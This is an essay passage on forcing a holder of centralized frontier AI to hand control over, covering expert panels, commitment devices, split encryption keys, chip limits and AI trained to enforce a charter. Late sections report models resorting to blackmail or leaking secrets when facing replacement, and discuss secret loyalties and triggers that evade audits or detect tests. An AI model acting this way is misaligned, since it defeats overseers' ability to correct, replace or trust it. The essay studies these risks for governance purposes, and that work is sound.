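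An AI panel could likewise ask whether ordinary institutions can manage the remaining danger. The WHO had prepared for the change, so emergency approvals of vaccines remained valid, and Tedros could call the committee back if the situation worsened. He also gave up little power, since the emergency mainly let him issue recommendations that governments could ignore. He could also have rejected the committee's advice. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox even though most members of a separate committee opposed it. If the holder of control over AI could overrule its experts like this, it would still be deciding for itself whether its control should end.

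Experts could also decide when an emergency begins. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, a note for Forethought, proposes an expert panel that would declare the start of an intelligence explosion. The panel would use technical benchmarks, investment and economic data as guides, but would make the final decision itself. The United States would promise in advance to respond to the declaration by pausing its most advanced AI development for a month and holding a convention on new treaties. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. MacAskill wants the panel to act before any country is far ahead of the rest, but he does not specify who would appoint its members.

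A false alarm would waste about a month, so this panel could act on fairly weak evidence. A panel that ended restrictions would need much stronger evidence, because its mistake might be irreversible. One reader of the proposal worried that the experts might declare an explosion merely because models had passed some benchmark, or that governments might wait for an explosion that never came while dangers from gradual progress built up. Gradual progress would also make the end harder to declare, since no single event would mark the end of the danger.

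Finke gives the final decision to the members of the agreement, so that an expert body cannot impose conditions they find too lax or too strict. Members would be more likely to respect a result they had voted for, but they might vote according to their position in the race. He assumes that American AI is about seven months ahead of Chinese AI. If that lead shrank under the cap, the United States would have a reason unrelated to safety to end the agreement, and China would have a reason to prolong it. Requiring everyone to agree would let either country block the other's choice, much as rival politicians in Bosnia can block the conditions for ending international supervision.

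It would be better to divide the decision between experts from outside the project, who could estimate the chance that danger remains, and a more representative body, which could decide beforehand how low that chance must be. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could reasonably decide how much risk to accept, but it would need experts to estimate the risk. A 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote, also combines expert and public judgment by calling for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

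The experts would still depend on the holder for evidence. If the holder's control could not be renewed while it withheld records, it would have a reason to release them, but control could also end while the danger remained. Under a safer rule, a holder that withheld records would lose the power to enforce the limits on AI to someone else, but the limits would stay in place.

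## Giving outsiders the means to enforce the handover

A rule that takes power away from a holder who disobeys works only if somebody can enforce it. England had a similar problem in the seventeenth century, when its kings kept breaking promises to their lenders.

### How the English Crown became a reliable borrower

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. He paid the interest but refused to repay the loan when it came due, and the lenders waited until 1628 to be repaid. In 1672 Charles II stopped payments on more than £1 million of debt. After James II lost the throne to William III and Mary II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, people became much more willing to lend to the government. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to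 3 per cent in 1731.

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that a ruler can make promises believable either by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting limits that prevent him from breaking them. Reputation tends to fail in a major war, because a king who may lose his throne cares little about whether he can borrow next year. After 1688 the English king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also just removed a king, so it could credibly threaten to remove another. King William had a reason to accept these limits because Parliament gave him enough money in return to fight France.

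The main challenge comes from *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, in which Pincus and Robinson agree that 1688 was a turning point but deny that new rules made it one. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments "ought to be held frequently", and a fourteenth-century law had already called for one every year. The change was that Parliament could now enforce the old rules. William wanted above all to stop Louis XIV of France, and only the Whig party would pay for a war large enough to do so, so he put up with limits he disliked. *1688 and All That* objects that English property rights had been relatively secure since the thirteenth century. Other critics note that interest rates did not fall immediately after 1688. Pincus and Robinson reply that lenders had simply refused to lend the earlier kings more, so the growth of the debt is better evidence than the interest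 rate on it.

A reply to the critics, by Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, identifies a new practice that would be useful for AI. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament granted William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year, then for four years. Cox measures the strength of this hold as

T / ((1 + r)ⁿ × (P + T)),

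where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, n the number of years before it could do so, P the king's permanent revenue and r the rate at which he discounted the future. William had about £2.2 million a year that Parliament could end within a year and £0.7 million that it could not. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the result is 69 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for James.

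Countries that supply an AI project could have the same kind of hold on it, but the delay matters more. If half of the project's computing power is abroad and the host countries can cut it off at once, their hold is 50 per cent by Cox's measure. Suppose instead that suppliers can only refuse to replace the project's chips when they wear out in five years. A project close to superintelligence might discount the future at 100 per cent a year, and then even a threat to replace none of the chips would give suppliers a hold of only 3 per cent (1/2⁵).

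North and Weingast concede that if the Crown had had a standing army, England's future would probably have been very different. After 1688 the king could not keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Superintelligence could give whoever controls AI the kind of power an army would have given the Crown, so outsiders would need to secure their means of enforcing the handover before superintelligence existed.

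### Promises that an aggressive government could fake

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could promise restraint if it alone had overwhelmingly powerful AI. They worry that rivals who feared for their survival might attack first. They consider four kinds of loss a government could accept to make its promise believable.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
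|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems follow published rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party |

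Sunk and instalment costs reveal very little about a government's intentions, as a simplified version of their model shows. Suppose that war would cost the United States 20, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The rivals will attack unless the government first spends some amount to reassure them. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 later. An aggressive government would therefore match any amount a restrained one would spend, so the rivals could not tell from the spending which kind they face.

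Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they change the government's later decision. Even an aggressive government will keep its promise if it would lose more than 100 by breaking it, so its rivals don't need to know whether it is aggressive.

But the 100 may grow while the penalty shrinks, as in the earlier example of a one-year promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A deposit that seems enormous today could be trivial after years of AI-driven economic growth. They speculate that the deposit could increase as the economy grows, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

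In the type shift problem, intentions change because voters choose new leaders or power changes the existing ones. Suppose the rivals would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from war. They will attack if they see more than a 20 per cent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. A penalty above 100 would also solve this problem, because it would deter a later, aggressive government. Changing intentions therefore most weaken promises that rest on character, such as those backed by appointing officials with a record of restraint.

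Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. Such reassurance does less for people who want control of AI back, since they can be sure that nobody will attack them and still have no say.

Both problems apply equally to a promise of devolution, but the two promises differ in other ways. A nuclear-armed rival can threaten war if it is not reassured, whereas citizens and companies usually can't. A government could also keep a promise of restraint forever without giving up any control. Devolution requires it to hand control over, and a government that is stalling may appear to be acting carefully.

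A deposit would be easier to design for a promise of devolution than for a promise of restraint. A government that had promised restraint could wait for its refund and then attack, so it is unclear when it should get the deposit back. With devolution, it could get the deposit back once the successor had taken over. The successor might refuse to confirm the handover in order to demand more, so a third party would have to certify it.

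Outsiders also need to know what the holder has. The US defence secretary can restrict reports on the most secret weapons programmes to a few senior members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest abolishing this power for weapons derived from AI. Congress could do that now, and the change would also help with the handover, because legislators cannot demand the return of something they don't know about.

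### Devices that could stop a holder

More ambitious proposals would give outsiders physical means to punish or disable a holder. The table compares how well each would work if the holder seized the site, copied the model weights or trained a new model.

| Device | If the holder seizes the site | If it copies the weights | If it trains a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or other assets held abroad | The host may destroy them first | The copy runs on chips at home | It needs enough chips at home |
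| Weapons limited to defence | It may remove the limits | The limits still hold | The model may design weapons without limits |
| Automatic loss of assets | It may disable the trigger | The copy survives the loss | The model escapes, unless building it also triggers the loss |
| Data centres in several countries | It gains one site, and the others can refuse to work for it | The copy runs at home | It trains more slowly |
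| Shared off-switches | It can remove them, given time | The copy runs on chips without switches | It uses chips without switches |
| Chips with built-in limits | Tampering should disable them | The copy runs on older chips | It uses older chips |
| Weights that need six of nine keys | It gets encrypted weights, unless the model is running | An encrypted copy is useless, but a decrypted one is beyond recall | The new model has no shared keys |

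Computing power is probably the best thing to hold abroad, because its owner can keep using it remotely. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest point out that to prevent this, the United States would have to strike the host and its real target at the same time. MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States.

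Losing half of its computing power might set the United States back only briefly. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, better algorithms would make up for the loss in roughly two to eight months.

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to off-switches, but he does not specify whether one of them could act alone. If so, any founder could threaten to shut the project down unless its demands were met. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown. Requiring three of the nine to agree would be a reasonable compromise, but American technicians could still remove any switch located in the United States.

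A control built into the chips would be harder to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. This processor could limit the size of training runs or where the chip works. It could perhaps also stop the chip every few months unless outsiders renewed their permission, which would be the closest equivalent to William's six-month customs grants.

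Such chips may take several years to develop, and according to the proposal, early versions may have to compromise on security. Governments would also have to trust the design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says there may be no inspector that every country would allow deep access to its AI programme, so it recommends open-source hardware that protects developers' secrets. Chips already in use could still be used to get around the limits, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says governments would need to manage them separately.

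Automatic loss has a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any party to the agreement formally complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could ensure their return by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could likewise make a holder automatically lose its data centres if it missed the handover date. A larger penalty would require more certainty that nobody could trigger it with forged evidence.

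Weapons that can fire only at an attacker would need to make up most of the holder's arsenal, and both sides would have an incentive to deceive the weapons' sensors. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over certain territory, would be easier to agree on. Either limit would protect outsiders from attack, but the holder would still control AI.

### Splitting the weights

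MacAskill would encrypt the model weights so that only six of the nine founding countries together could unlock them. The mathematics for this is old and reliable. To split the secret number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points fix the line, and so reveal that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. For six of nine, the method uses a curve with five random coefficients,

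f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₅x⁵,

where s is the secret key and each country receives one point. *FLSSM* (2025), a paper on secure data storage, describes the full version, which does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.

The weak point is that a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Once six countries have approved the model's use in an American data centre, the decrypted weights are in America, and anyone who copies them no longer needs the keys.

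Cryptographers have a partial answer: run the model while its weights stay split. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses a two-party version, which splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. A weight of 5 might become 1,847 and −1,842. The parties can then calculate the model's answer together without either seeing the weights. If several countries ran a model this way, any country whose part was essential could stop it by withdrawing its computers, so the project would need their continued consent. But multiplying split numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, which makes a large model much slower. The method in *SecureRouter* also assumes that everyone follows the procedure, even if they are curious about each other's data, and a holder trying to seize control would not follow it.

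### A veto can also block the handover

All these devices can stop or punish a holder, but none makes it hand anything over, and some could even obstruct a handover. Under MacAskill's treaty, for example, the United States would have enough votes to block the release of the weights, so six other founders might have enough keys to unlock the weights but no legal right to release them.

Suppose the United States wants to misuse the AI and each of the other eight founders has a 20 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the United States will find the five partners it needs about 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose the founders are considering a proper handover. Each of the other eight has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, but the United States, which would lose the most, has only a 20 per cent chance. The handover goes ahead 83 per cent of the time if any six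 keys are enough, but at most 19 per cent of the time if American consent is also necessary.

In this example the American veto does nothing to prevent American misuse, because the United States would not veto its own plan. It mainly blocks the handover. Real allies would not decide independently, since the United States could pressure all of them at once, but that would not make the veto less of an obstacle.

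The treaty could instead borrow the method used for the Iran sanctions. On an agreed date, named successors would receive the weights unless six founders voted for a short delay. This would be much safer than publishing the weights, because nobody can take back a published model. The rule could still transfer a dangerous model to people who were not ready for it, so the successors would have to meet safety standards before that date.

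### Making sure that something changes hands

A staged transfer would limit what either side could lose by trusting the other. In the earlier invented example, a holder lost 220 by giving up control after a year. If it gave up control in ten equal steps, it would lose 22 at each step, and outsiders could pay it 25 after each one. If they failed to pay, the holder would lose at most 22 and could stop the transfer.

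The stages could also prepare the successor, which might first run an older model under supervision, then run the newest one on its own chips, and finally train a model itself. Outsiders could check its safeguards at each stage, and the holder would find it harder to claim that nobody else was competent.

A staged handover can fail if the holder's power grows between stages. Suppose the holder gives up a tenth of its chips every three months. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the remaining nine-tenths can do about 18 per cent more after three months than all the chips could at the start. The schedule should therefore specify the successor's share of total capability, counting algorithms as well as chips. It would also have to require the holder to share its research, or the successor could receive half of the chips and still be far behind.

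Successors would need less help if independent developers survived the period of central control. MacAskill's project would hire one or more existing companies, so their research teams could stay together. But it would own the models they built, and it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Companies outside the project, bound by the treaty's training limit, would fall further behind every month. The project could keep them capable by giving them its older models and paying them to test its newest ones. But each surviving company would be another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model, and another competitor if the restrictions failed.

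The best protection against a holder that secretly keeps a copy of the weights is still a successor with as much computing power. MacAskill's plan already provides much of what this requires, because it would put half of the computing power outside the United States, on the other founders' territory, and give those founders eight of the nine keys. If the treaty also let any six founders release the weights, they could complete the handover without the United States.

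They could also use the same power to take over the project themselves, and countries outside the group would be no better off. One remedy would be to give countries outside the founding group some of the keys and data centres. The United States would probably resist even the milder version. Patell and Guest think it is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and are not sure it should.

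The United States' partners might get more by bargaining together, and MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition first. They could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They should use that leverage to secure the release rule as well as keys and off-switches, because shutting a project down would not give anyone else the use of its AI.

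## Using AI systems to guarantee the handover

Keys, off-switches and chips held abroad would restrain a holder from outside. A more radical idea is to have the project's own AI systems enforce the handover. Every earlier holder of exceptional power relied on people, whom a determined ruler could bribe, frighten, replace or persuade that the emergency was not over. AI systems trained to obey the project's charter might work for the holder until the end date, then refuse its orders and help the successor take over.

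### How AI could keep a rule in force

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AI could do this. Lock-in means making an institution, a rule or a set of values very hard to change later. Karnofsky (2021) had conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own account of lock-in was hand-wavy and had no in-depth technical report behind it.

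Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with how AGI could store the intentions behind a rule. Later generations have to guess what the drafters of a written constitution would have thought about problems they never met. With AGI, the drafters could teach an AI how their rule applies to many difficult cases, store it, and have a new copy started whenever someone needed a ruling. Computers can also store the AI almost without errors. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given digit, independently of the others. If the majority of three copies decides each digit, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about 0.03 per cent, and with five copies to about 0.001 per cent. If copies were kept in different countries, the stored AI would survive any local disaster.

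Human officials carrying out the rule would also want money, status and a long life. Designers might build AI systems that pursue only the institution's goal, and could test them in thousands of simulated crises. An AI that keeps learning might still drift from its original goal. To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, or have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For a difficult decision, it could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed.

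The last step is enforcement. Past regimes fell to invasion, rebellion, new technology or the death of a leader. If loyal AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, a government would not need human supporters, so no general could stage a coup and no strike could stop it. AI systems also do not age, but this may matter less, since an analysis cited in *AGI and Lock-in* found that without ageing the average dictator would rule only four years longer. In that paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution enforced this way, it could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years.

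The same methods that could keep a holder in control for ever could also make it leave. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who disagree might solve commitment problems by jointly designing AI systems to enforce a compromise.

They argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider the arguments about storage and enforcement solid, but are less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goal and keep it there. They also assume that researchers have solved a fairly easy version of the alignment problem, in which the AI is no smarter than a human and has no competitors, so its makers can use slow and expensive safety methods. They do not claim that this would be possible as soon as AGI arrives.

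For a handover, that last point is the main objection. Governments would centralize AI because nobody could yet control it reliably, so at the start of the acute risk period nobody could build the lock either. By the time researchers knew how, the holder might be strong enough to refuse it. A treaty could oblige the holder to install the lock as soon as it worked, but the holder might break that promise too. On the other hand, the rule would have to last only a few years, so the ability to preserve a goal for a million years, the most striking part of the argument, adds very little here.

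### AI systems that follow laws and treaties

Lawyers have been working on a more modest version. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to their principals (the people they work for), but only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps their principals and they can probably get away with it. Existing law already gives human agents their own duty to obey the law whatever their principals want, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains.

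O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials who break it. They would require anyone deploying an AI agent there to show first that it follows the law. In one of their scenarios, a president who is losing an election secretly orders military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his campaign bus and drive it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused or told a journalist. South Korea's martial law failed in 2024 partly because its security forces hesitated, and a government staffed by AI agents that obey illegal orders would lose that protection.

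*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the idea to agreements between states. It cites experiments in which people were more dishonest when they delegated a task to a machine, and machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than human helpers did. Training AI to refuse would therefore partly restore a safeguard that is lost when machines replace people who might have refused.

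A treaty-following AI obeys its government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would look for possible breaches, find the relevant article and compare plausible readings of it, using an arbitration body's rulings if necessary. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance exceeded a limit, which the treaty might set. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and the holder of a central AI project orders its AI to move half the chips to an army base a month before the handover. If the AI puts the chance of a breach at 30 per cent, it refuses. The holder might then order it to move a few chips a day, so the AI would also have to judge the orders together.

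A treaty is better than domestic law for a handover, because the holder cannot rewrite a treaty alone unless the treaty gives it enough votes. Under domestic law, AI officials who followed the law would have obeyed every president who got around a term limit by amending the constitution. A holder bound by a treaty could still look for loopholes, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists as an open question how to make AI obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter. The field is young, and even O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

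### Writing the rule and training it in

Suppose the charter of an AI project contains this rule: "From 1 January 2032, do no work for the present board, and help the successor named in the treaty to take over." The AI can follow this rule only if it knows the date, but the board controls what it sees and could keep telling it that the year was 2031. Under a safer rule, similar to the renewable permission suggested for chips, the AI would serve the board only while it received a new permit every month, carrying a digital signature that only outsiders could produce.

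The board could also prepare ahead of time to evade the rule. In December 2031, it might order a new model without the rule, or weapons that work without any AI. Patell and Guest raise this as a second problem for promises of restraint, because a guarantee about AI systems does not cover what those systems have already invented. The rule would therefore have to forbid preparations to evade it, but a new data centre or a better drone could have an innocent purpose. If the AI refused everything that might help the board stay in power, it would be of little use during the emergency.

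Refusing orders is also much safer than carrying out the transfer. If the AI refuses by mistake, the project sits idle until people correct the error, whereas a mistaken transfer could give superintelligence to the wrong people. To make the transfer at all, the AI would need the passwords and authority to act against the board's wishes. It would be better for the AI only to stop working for the board, and for people outside the project to use their keys to release the weights.

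Training AI systems to guarantee the handover would also be difficult. AI companies already publish specifications of how their models should behave, but models do not follow them reliably. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still described reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem, since users can often get a model to do what its developers tried to forbid. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests in which leading models faced replacement by a newer version or a change in their company's goals, both of which a handover would involve. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to.

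Even a small failure rate would matter, because a holder can ask again. A soldier who refuses an illegal order will probably refuse it the next day too, but an AI might obey the same order when it is reworded. If an AI refuses 99.9 per cent of the time and the holder tries 1,000 wordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. In practice they would not be, and a single act of obedience might not be enough to keep control. But the AI's record with ordinary users would be weak evidence of how it would behave towards an owner with unlimited time and full access.

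Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The rule inside the AI would therefore need external protection, such as encrypting the weights so that the holder cannot decrypt them alone.

It is also hard to know why an AI has refused. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models to identify customary international law, the models described the correct method, but further questioning revealed that they had run a general literature search instead. An AI could likewise explain the handover clause perfectly while something else determined its behaviour.

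### Passing the rule to the next generation

An AI project would replace its models often, and the old models would help build the new ones. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee under which each model would help build its successor only if the successor had the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. They expect this to be extremely hard, since researchers cannot yet reliably control even one generation of models.

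Even a small risk of losing the rule in each generation would add up. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on the rule intact, the rule would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations (0.95¹⁰). At 99 per cent, that chance would be about 90 per cent. During an intelligence explosion, ten generations might take only a year or two. Inspectors could check each new model before the project used it, but this would slow the project down. The holder could also use human engineers and an older AI that had never had the rule to build the next model.

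The project could avoid the problem by not building stronger models. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution that never improved its AI would never have to test a system more capable than its testers. This kind of lock would therefore be easier to maintain under a halt like the one MIRI's researchers propose than in a project racing towards superintelligence, although the racing project needs it more.

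### Proving it to outsiders

According to Patell and Guest, outsiders would have to believe that the AI systems they know about will behave as promised and that no powerful secret systems exist. They would also need evidence that nobody had altered a model since its inspection. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, which few governments would welcome.

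Cullen O'Keefe gives a commercial example in *Law-Following AI 3*. Two companies agree to split the profits from AGI so that neither has to race. But one of them could have its AI create a second AI that earns money secretly and posts cheques straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so its partner could not claim a share. O'Keefe suggests terms that would make such a deal easier to trust:

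- All advanced AI agents that either company trains, uses or benefits from must follow the law, and must treat the agreement as binding on them.
- A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, may examine the agents and how they were developed.
- Wherever the agreement is ambiguous, the reading that restricts the agents more applies.
- In a legal dispute, neither company may use AI that the other cannot use on equal terms.

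The third term would suit a handover well because the AI would stop working for the holder if it was unclear whether the end date had passed. But O'Keefe acknowledges that his agreement would probably not be watertight, and an inspector could still miss a hidden loyalty.

A model with a secret loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it should. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train simple loyalties of this kind into openly available models, and that audits examining only a model's answers miss them. It also mentions a widely deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, set out four defences: securing the computers, checking the training data, examining the finished model and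 monitoring it in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that companies will pay for the necessary research without government help.

Most of their report concerns foreign spies, criminals and rogue employees, which are threats the developer helps defend against. In a handover, the developer itself is the main suspect. It controls the computers and the training data, and it decides how much outsiders see.

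*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* distinguishes secret loyalties partly by the range of situations that trigger them. A holder of centralized control who wanted to keep it would need only a very narrow loyalty, triggered when the handover began. Inspectors could simulate the handover, but the model might detect the test, or the trigger might include a password they could not guess. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that testers cannot generate every input. They propose supervising a model closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, and reading its internal computations for signs of its real goal. An institution could do both with its own AI, but outsiders would need deep access to do either. Supervision would also have to continue through the handover.

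The holder needs only one powerful model without the handover rule, so outsiders have to be right about every model. Imperfect guarantees can still help. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could require a public process for changing its models' specifications, audit any removal of a guarantee, and let very few people use the altered models. Removing the handover rule would then involve more people and leave records that an engineer who objected could show to a court or a newspaper.

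### What a successful lock could do wrong

If researchers overcome all this and the lock works, the AI will enforce whatever the charter says, including its mistakes. The charter might name a successor that a dictator has since taken over, or one that no longer exists. It might set an end date that falls during a real emergency. Human officials would notice and improvise, but an AI trained to ignore every excuse for delay might follow the charter anyway.

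Developers may also need to correct the AI itself. Safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people retrain them or switch them off, because a faulty AI that resisted correction could be catastrophic. A lock deliberately removes some of people's ability to make such corrections. Patell and Guest list this as a major risk of a guarantee that passes from one generation to the next. They add that the same technique could lock in malicious principles as easily as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

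One compromise is for the AI to refuse the holder's orders after the end date but never resist being switched off. Retraining it would require the consent of both the holder and outsiders. If a fault appeared, either side could halt the system while they agreed on a repair. A holder who lost control could still switch everything off out of spite, so hospitals and power stations should not depend on the project alone. A holder could also block repairs to get an extension, so the treaty would need a neutral body able to approve them if the holder refused.

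How dangerous a mistake would be depends on how much the lock covers.

| | Lock on the end date | Lock on values |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must judge | Whether the holder's authority has expired | What the charter's values require in any situation |
| How long the lock must last | Until the successor takes over | Indefinitely |
| How inspectors can test it | By simulating attempts to stay | Only by sampling an endless range of cases |
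| Likely result of a mistake | An idle project or a badly timed handover | A wrong principle that nobody can remove |
| Who could exploit it | Whoever chooses the date and the successor | Whoever writes the values |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that permanently locking in some values may be needed to protect basic human rights, or to stop a later government from locking in something worse. But a lock made during an emergency would settle the far future in a hurry, which temporary control was meant to avoid. People also change their minds about what is right. A reader of O'Keefe's post observed that an AI that followed the law in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis.

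A lock meant only to guarantee the handover could later be extended to enforce other rules. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a group does not have to decide at the start what to make permanent. It could begin with a few decades of stability and extend them gradually, and much of the work, such as building the means to inspect important AI systems, would come at the beginning. Once inspectors and tested models were in place to enforce an end date, adding another rule would take little effort. The lock should therefore also expire, as soon as an independent body has confirmed that the successor is in control.

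People should be able to amend the end date and any values in the charter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few methods that people have approved, such as democratic votes. The AI would then follow an amended charter only if the amendment had gone through the proper procedure. A holder who wants to stay in power would therefore have an obvious reason to target that procedure.

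Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the end date is dangerously early. If nobody can change it, the risk of a bad outcome is 10 per cent. If a vote can postpone it, and voters catch four-fifths of such mistakes, that risk falls to 2 per cent. But if there is also a 4 per cent chance that the holder pressures voters into an extension it doesn't need, the total risk is about 6 per cent, which is still lower than with a fixed date. If the holder can seek an extension ten times, with the same risk each time, the chance that it gets at least one improperly rises to about a third (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

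Extensions should therefore be few and short, and each should need a larger majority than the last, as Bruce Ackerman proposed, with the holder's own votes excluded. Changes to the charter's values could follow a slower procedure, since they are less likely to be urgent. The holder would also have the world's most capable AI to help it win these votes. O'Keefe's rule for legal disputes could apply here too, so that the holder could use its AI in the campaign only if its opponents had the same AI on equal terms.
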